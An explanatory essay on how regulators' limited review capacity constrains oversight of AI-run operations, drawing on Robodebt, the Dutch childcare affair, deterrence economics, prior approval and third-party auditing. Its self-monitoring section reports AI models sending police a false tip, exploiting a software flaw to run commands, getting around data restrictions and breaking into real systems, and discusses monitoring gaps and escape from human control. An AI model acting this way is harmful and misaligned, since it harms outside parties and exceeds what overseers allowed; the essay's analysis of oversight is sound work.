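Sending more cases to people can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who becomes less careful as the queue grows. If the AI refers too few cases, it lets dangerous ones through, and if it refers too many, the tired reviewer approves them, so the safest number of referrals is in between. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the paper has no data on real reviewers.

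### How people defer to machines

Under the formula, h falls close to zero when an official approves everything without reading it, so a regulator that measures only speed will record its best results when its officials have stopped checking.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and experiments in medicine have found it even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

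The average effect may be smaller. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review of earlier research, found that wrong advice from computer systems raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26 percent. Neither study involved financial examiners, who may have more time than radiologists but often work with less definite standards.

People may also defer more to an AI system as they get used to it, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The paper, which covers an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its AI systems is safe, also warns of a circular problem if AI helps write the monitoring and logging software that people later use to oversee it.

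According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A regulator can check whether its officials have these by recording how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the AI, and by testing them with planted errors.

A regulator's officials can avoid the limit on speed by approving a method once instead of approving every case. But if the method is wrong, the error affects everyone the method applies to.

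### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year.

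This produced false debts for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would spread their income as A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, including the fortnights when they had truthfully reported nothing, and the system would calculate that they owed money.

Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, Robodebt sent out about 20,000 notices a week. If 1 percent of notices were wrong, the old process would affect 200 people a year, while Robodebt at its peak rate would affect more than 10,000. To keep the number at 200, Robodebt's error rate would have to be about one-fiftieth of the officials' rate. Robodebt was less accurate than the officials because it no longer obtained pay records from employers.

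In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Robodebt lacked several safeguards besides the human check. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme went ahead even though government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way would not be lawful. The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the people it pursued, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old to show that they didn't owe the debt. And nothing forced the government to stop when it lost. From 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that such debts had no legal basis, but the government neither appealed nor changed the method, and continued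 to send out notices until late 2019.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. Early estimates put the number at about 26,000, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000 victims. Many lost their savings or homes. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

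Software was only part of the cause. From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past cases to score each application for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the model counted not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Immigrants therefore faced extra scrutiny, and any errors officials found could make the model's choice look justified.

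Harsh rules then turned small mistakes into large debts. If a parent couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who received €10,000 and was €100 short on their own contribution could therefore have to repay the full amount.

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system had a human reviewer for each high-risk application. But according to Amnesty, the reviewers weren't told why the model had given a high score. They couldn't properly check the score because they couldn't tell whether the model had found something suspicious or had merely reacted to a parent's nationality. Parents had trouble defending themselves too, because the authority often didn't tell them what they had done wrong. The courts could have limited the damage, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing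 repayments until October 2019.

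## Can rules be designed to need less oversight?

Lawmakers and regulators can design rules that need less checking, but every method has a limit that fast-growing AI-run operations may reach. Higher fines work only up to what a firm can pay. Firms can game simple rules, and requiring approval in advance creates a queue. Regulators can also leave most of the checking to firms or private evaluators, but someone then has to check their work.

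### Higher fines

The economist Gary Becker set out the case for using fines in place of examiners in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of punishment × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a lender can make an extra $1 million by skipping affordability checks. If the regulator would catch the lender half the time, any fine above $2 million makes skipping the checks unprofitable. If the regulator then examines a tenth as many lenders and the chance of being caught falls to 5 percent, the fine has to exceed $20 million. If the chance falls tenfold again, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Raising a fine costs a government far less than hiring examiners, so on this reasoning a regulator could keep up with any amount of growth by raising fines.

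How large a fine needs to be depends on the chance of catching the firm, not the chance of reading a particular file. A random sample of 500 files will almost certainly expose a lender that breaks the rule on 1 percent of its loans, however large the lender is. Growth therefore doesn't always call for larger fines. Fines do have to rise when the regulator examines a smaller share of firms, or when violations are rare or well hidden.

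A lender can't lose more than it has. If it is worth $50 million and would gain $1 million by cheating, no fine will deter it once its chance of punishment falls below 2 percent. AI could tighten this limit, because it lets a lender make many more loans, and so gain more from cheating, without adding much capital. If the gain rises to $10 million while the lender's worth stays the same, the regulator has to catch it at least 20 percent of the time. Bans and prison sentences for managers can add to the deterrent, since managers still face them when the firm is bankrupt.

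Fines can also be too small to deter the largest firms. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, many AI firms are so big that penalties from agencies such as the FTC amount to "little more than a budget line". Legislators could raise the maximum fines, but courts may be reluctant to impose a $200 million fine for a $1 million violation. If every breach carries the same enormous fine, a firm that has decided to break the rules also has no reason to choose a small breach over a large one.

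Accidents are harder to deter than deliberate cheating. The threat of a large fine gives a lender a reason to look for faults in its AI, but also a reason not to record the ones it finds. Regulators often reduce penalties for firms that report their own violations, partly so that firms have less reason to hide faults.

### When violations outrun enforcement

Becker's formula treats the chance of punishment as fixed. Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy, pointed out in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009) that this chance falls as violations rise, because an enforcement agency can handle only a limited number of cases. Suppose a regulator can punish 100 violations a year, the fine is 10 and the gain from each violation is 1.

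| Violations in a year | Chance of punishment | Expected fine | Does breaking the rule pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 percent | 10 | No |
| 500 | 20 percent | 2 | No |
| 1,000 | 10 percent | 1 | Break-even |
| 2,000 | 5 percent | 0.5 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 2 percent | 0.2 | Yes |

Deterrence collapses above 1,000 violations. The general formula is

tipping point = cases handled × fine ÷ gain

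With 5,000 firms that might break the rule, the same regulator with the same budget could end up in either of two stable situations. If nearly all firms obey, a firm that considers cheating faces an almost certain fine of 10, so it obeys too. If nearly all firms cheat, each faces an expected fine of only 0.2, so it keeps cheating.

A temporary shock can therefore do lasting damage. If a vendor's faulty model update puts 2,000 lenders in breach at once, and each lender expects to pay only half as much in fines as the fix would cost, it has little financial reason to fix the fault. Ordering the vendor to fix it might solve the problem, but not if each lender has configured the model differently.

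The regulator can also recover from a collapse in compliance without permanently adding staff. If all 5,000 firms are cheating, it needs to handle more than 500 cases a year, but only until they stop. Kleiman also suggested concentrating enforcement. The regulator could announce that it will spend all its effort on 900 named firms. Each would then face an expected fine of at least 1.1 for cheating, so obeying would be cheaper. Once those firms comply, the regulator adds the next 900 to the list and warns that any firm already on it that relapses will be pursued first. It could cover all the firms in six rounds with the original 100 cases a year.

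Kleiman developed these ideas mainly for street crime and probation. Firms also obey rules because of their reputation, their lawyers or their own sense of what is right, so their compliance probably wouldn't collapse at a precise point. But if AI increases violations faster than the regulator's capacity grows, compliance could fall suddenly, and small changes in the regulator's budget would give little warning.

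### Simple rules against complex ones

Regulators can also write rules that take less work to check. Banking is an unusually good test because its regulators have used both a simple rule and a complex one for the same purpose. Both rules require a bank to have enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) relative to its assets.

The simple rule is a leverage ratio, which treats all assets alike. A bank with $100 billion in assets and $4 billion in capital has a ratio of 4 percent. The complex rule gives safer assets less weight. If the bank's weights average 40 percent, its weighted assets are $40 billion and its ratio is 10 percent. The first international agreement, in 1988, had only five weights, and a person could do the sums on paper. By 2012, Haldane and Madouros report, a large bank needed several million calculations, many of them based on the bank's own models.

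Researchers tested whether risk-weighted capital ratios or leverage ratios had better predicted which banks got into trouble in the financial crisis. They studied about 100 banks worldwide that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government help. Those 37 banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a highly significant difference.

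The result reversed for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted these failures, but the leverage ratio alone did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complex rules may work better in a simple environment. Another possible explanation is that American banks already faced a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets while staying within it.

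In another test, they fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to random samples of the American banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. With 100 banks in the sample, the model did worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it did better than the equal-chance assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and government debt the bank held.

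About 5 percent of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 contains only about five failures, too few to estimate the effects of five indicators. Someone overseeing AI-run lending will have millions of decisions to learn from, and may do much better at finding ordinary errors with a complex model. But a model meant to predict disasters has to learn from past disasters, and there may be hardly any. Frequent updates to the lending system reduce the useful data further, because the failures of last year's version may reveal little about this year's.

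The usual objection to simple rules is that firms can game them. Under a leverage ratio, $100 billion of speculative loans requires no more capital than $100 billion of government bonds, so a bank that wants higher returns has a reason to buy the loans. The ratio then becomes a worse guide to the bank's safety. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. Haldane and Madouros accept this problem and propose giving the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio equal standing, so that a bank that games one may still be constrained by the other. This is harder to game, but the regulator has to check both ratios. They also want fewer, far more experienced supervisors alongside the shorter rulebook.

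A comparable rule for AI might limit how fast a new model can spread. Suppose a lender could use a new version of its model for no more than 1 percent of loans in the first week. At 100,000 loans a day, a fault that spoils one loan in 100 would produce 50 bad loans in five working days instead of 5,000. A computer could check compliance from the lender's logs, so nobody would have to judge the model. The lender could try to evade the limit by calling a major change a new "setting" instead of a new version. The rule also does nothing about faults that take longer than a week to appear, unless someone looks for them.

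Outright bans, the plainest form of Beer's reduction of variety, need the least judgement. But they tend to get longer as they are developed. The Volcker rule was meant to stop American banks from trading on their own account, and its consultation document alone ran to 298 pages.

### Approval before use

Another option is to require firms to prove that a system is safe before they use it. In the US, for example, a company can't market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's power over drug companies to its control over which drugs can be sold.

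Under ordinary supervision, systems that the regulator lacks the capacity to examine keep making decisions. Prior approval keeps them out of use until they are reviewed, so the public faces delays instead of harm. It also gives firms a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. American drug companies pay the FDA for reviews, and these fees funded about 65 percent of its work, according to a 2022 estimate cited by the AI Now Institute. The institute thinks this gives the industry too much influence, since the FDA negotiates the arrangement with the companies every five years and reports to them on how it used their money.

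Delays can become severe before a regulator reaches full capacity. Applications arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others, so a few busy weeks create a backlog that takes time to clear. The table uses the standard formula for a single queue with random arrivals and review times: average time to a decision = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per year − applications per year).

| Applications per year, if the regulator can review 100 | Average time to a decision |
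| --- | --- |
| 80 | 18 days |
| 90 | 5 weeks |
| 95 | 10 weeks |
| 99 | 1 year |
| More than 100 | Grows without limit |

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the systems do. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in 20 would cause $100 million of harm, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those. Each review then prevents $4 million of harm on average. If each safe system brings customers $1 million of benefit a week, requiring approval is worth a delay of about four weeks. It would therefore be worthwhile at 80 applications a year but not at 95. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, a much longer wait would be reasonable.

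Requiring approval for every update works badly for AI systems that change often. If 50 lenders each modified their model weekly, they would submit 2,600 applications a year, and by the time the regulator approved a version, the lender would want to use a much later one. Some updates fix faults, and delaying those prolongs the harm. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. The maker can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need a new approval for each change within it. The FDA still has to check whether makers follow their plans.

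Lawmakers also have to decide what needs approval. The AI Now Institute asks whether every company that develops AI for its own use, such as Walmart, is part of the AI market. A rule that applies only when a system is sold would not cover systems that a lender builds for itself, or what AI developers do with their newest models before release. Testing before release can also miss rare failures.

### Firms that monitor themselves

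A regulator can save much more work by having firms monitor their own AI and then auditing the monitoring. Firms have the logs, the computers and the people who built the system. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic described a search of roughly 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent, and Claude read those. At one minute per record, about 100 people would have needed a year to read them.

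An outside auditor can test the firm's monitoring without repeating that work, by planting faults in the records and counting how many the monitoring finds. If the monitoring catches all of 300 planted faults, the auditor can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than 1 percent of similar faults, however large the operation. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of faults the auditor didn't think to plant.

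Aviation has the longest record with a related arrangement. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf. By the 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. Flying became steadily safer over those decades, so delegation clearly could work.

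Oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX failed. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Late in development, Boeing had let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as originally planned. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this, but key engineers certifying the aircraft did not.

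*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House of Representatives committee report, found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees in that role who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA was therefore relying on people whose employer wanted the aircraft finished. It was also relying on a safety analysis that a later change had made obsolete. An analysis could easily become obsolete in the same way at a lender that updates its model weekly.

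Self-monitoring at AI developers has a shorter record. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, so it never reached detectives. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Most of the delay was in detection, since the company itself took more than two months to discover the incident, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

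The tip did little harm, and Anthropic made the incident public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also discloses cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around restrictions on data. The company says it notified every government agency involved, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Without Anthropic's monitoring, the police would probably never have known who sent the tip. But nobody outside the company can tell how many similar actions its monitoring missed.

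In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, the company came across records the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic widened its search to 481 million records only after this discovery, and found nothing else as serious, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outside reader had exposed the gap before METR read anything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes another lapse, an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that the company hadn't noticed at the time.

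METR's reviews show how much an auditor can learn from a company's own account. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if monitoring stays as good as it is now.

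The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact their review or stop its publication, though it did neither. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment, but this adds little independence because AI judges often favour models like themselves.

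METR had much better access for two studies in November, but the public still couldn't see much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR was free to disclose the redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between what the company told the public and what it told METR. Anthropic's public report said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

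That difference matters because a large enough speed-up is a warning sign under Anthropic's own safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An audit of self-monitoring can therefore be informative even when the firm controls what the public sees. A regulator that relied on the published version would have missed some of the most useful findings.

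### Private evaluators under public licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI firms. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of harmful errors, and every AI firm would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes, and could lose their licences if they failed.

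The FCA might oversee ten evaluators instead of 35,500 financial firms. Evaluators could also pay AI specialists more than a government agency can. Their income would grow with their workload, without a legislature having to raise a budget each year.

Firms may choose lenient evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment that measured this problem and tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely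 to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The same design could work for AI-run operations. Suppose the FCA assigned each of its ten evaluators to firms at random, and its own examiners rechecked 300 of the decisions each evaluator had approved. At an hour each, the 3,000 rechecks would occupy about two examiners for a year. If they found no mistakes, the FCA could be fairly confident that no more than about 1 percent of each evaluator's approvals were wrong, however many firms the evaluators covered. But examiners who disagree about whether a loan was fair can't settle it with a better instrument, because fairness isn't a physical quantity like the pollution that auditors measure.

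The licensing of advanced AI evaluators became part of a US political dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to be licensed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

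In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the draft stronger than that bill, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He thinks passing the draft might have been no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the draft better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state law.

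Licensing evaluators could have drawbacks. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and a demanding licence might leave only one or two eligible. A government could also threaten to withdraw a licence from an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Evaluation can start without licences, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part voluntarily in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But companies can leave a voluntary scheme, and without licences a government cannot withdraw one from an evaluator that is too lenient with its clients.

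Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only powers that Anthropic could withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The New York Fed, by contrast, has legal powers over the banks it supervises and rotates its senior staff.

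Gyges is right that METR lacks formal authority, but probably too pessimistic about what it can do without it. METR has repeatedly published conclusions uncomfortable for Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the company's February report hadn't adequately supported its claims about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Publicity can embarrass a company into improving a report, but it can't force the company to stop using a model.

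Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI developers don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Even an independent, licensed evaluator would have to rely on its own judgement, and a government without the same expertise would struggle to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Licensing could therefore work sooner for lenders than for AI developers, because examiners can at least check an evaluator's approvals against loan files and existing rules.
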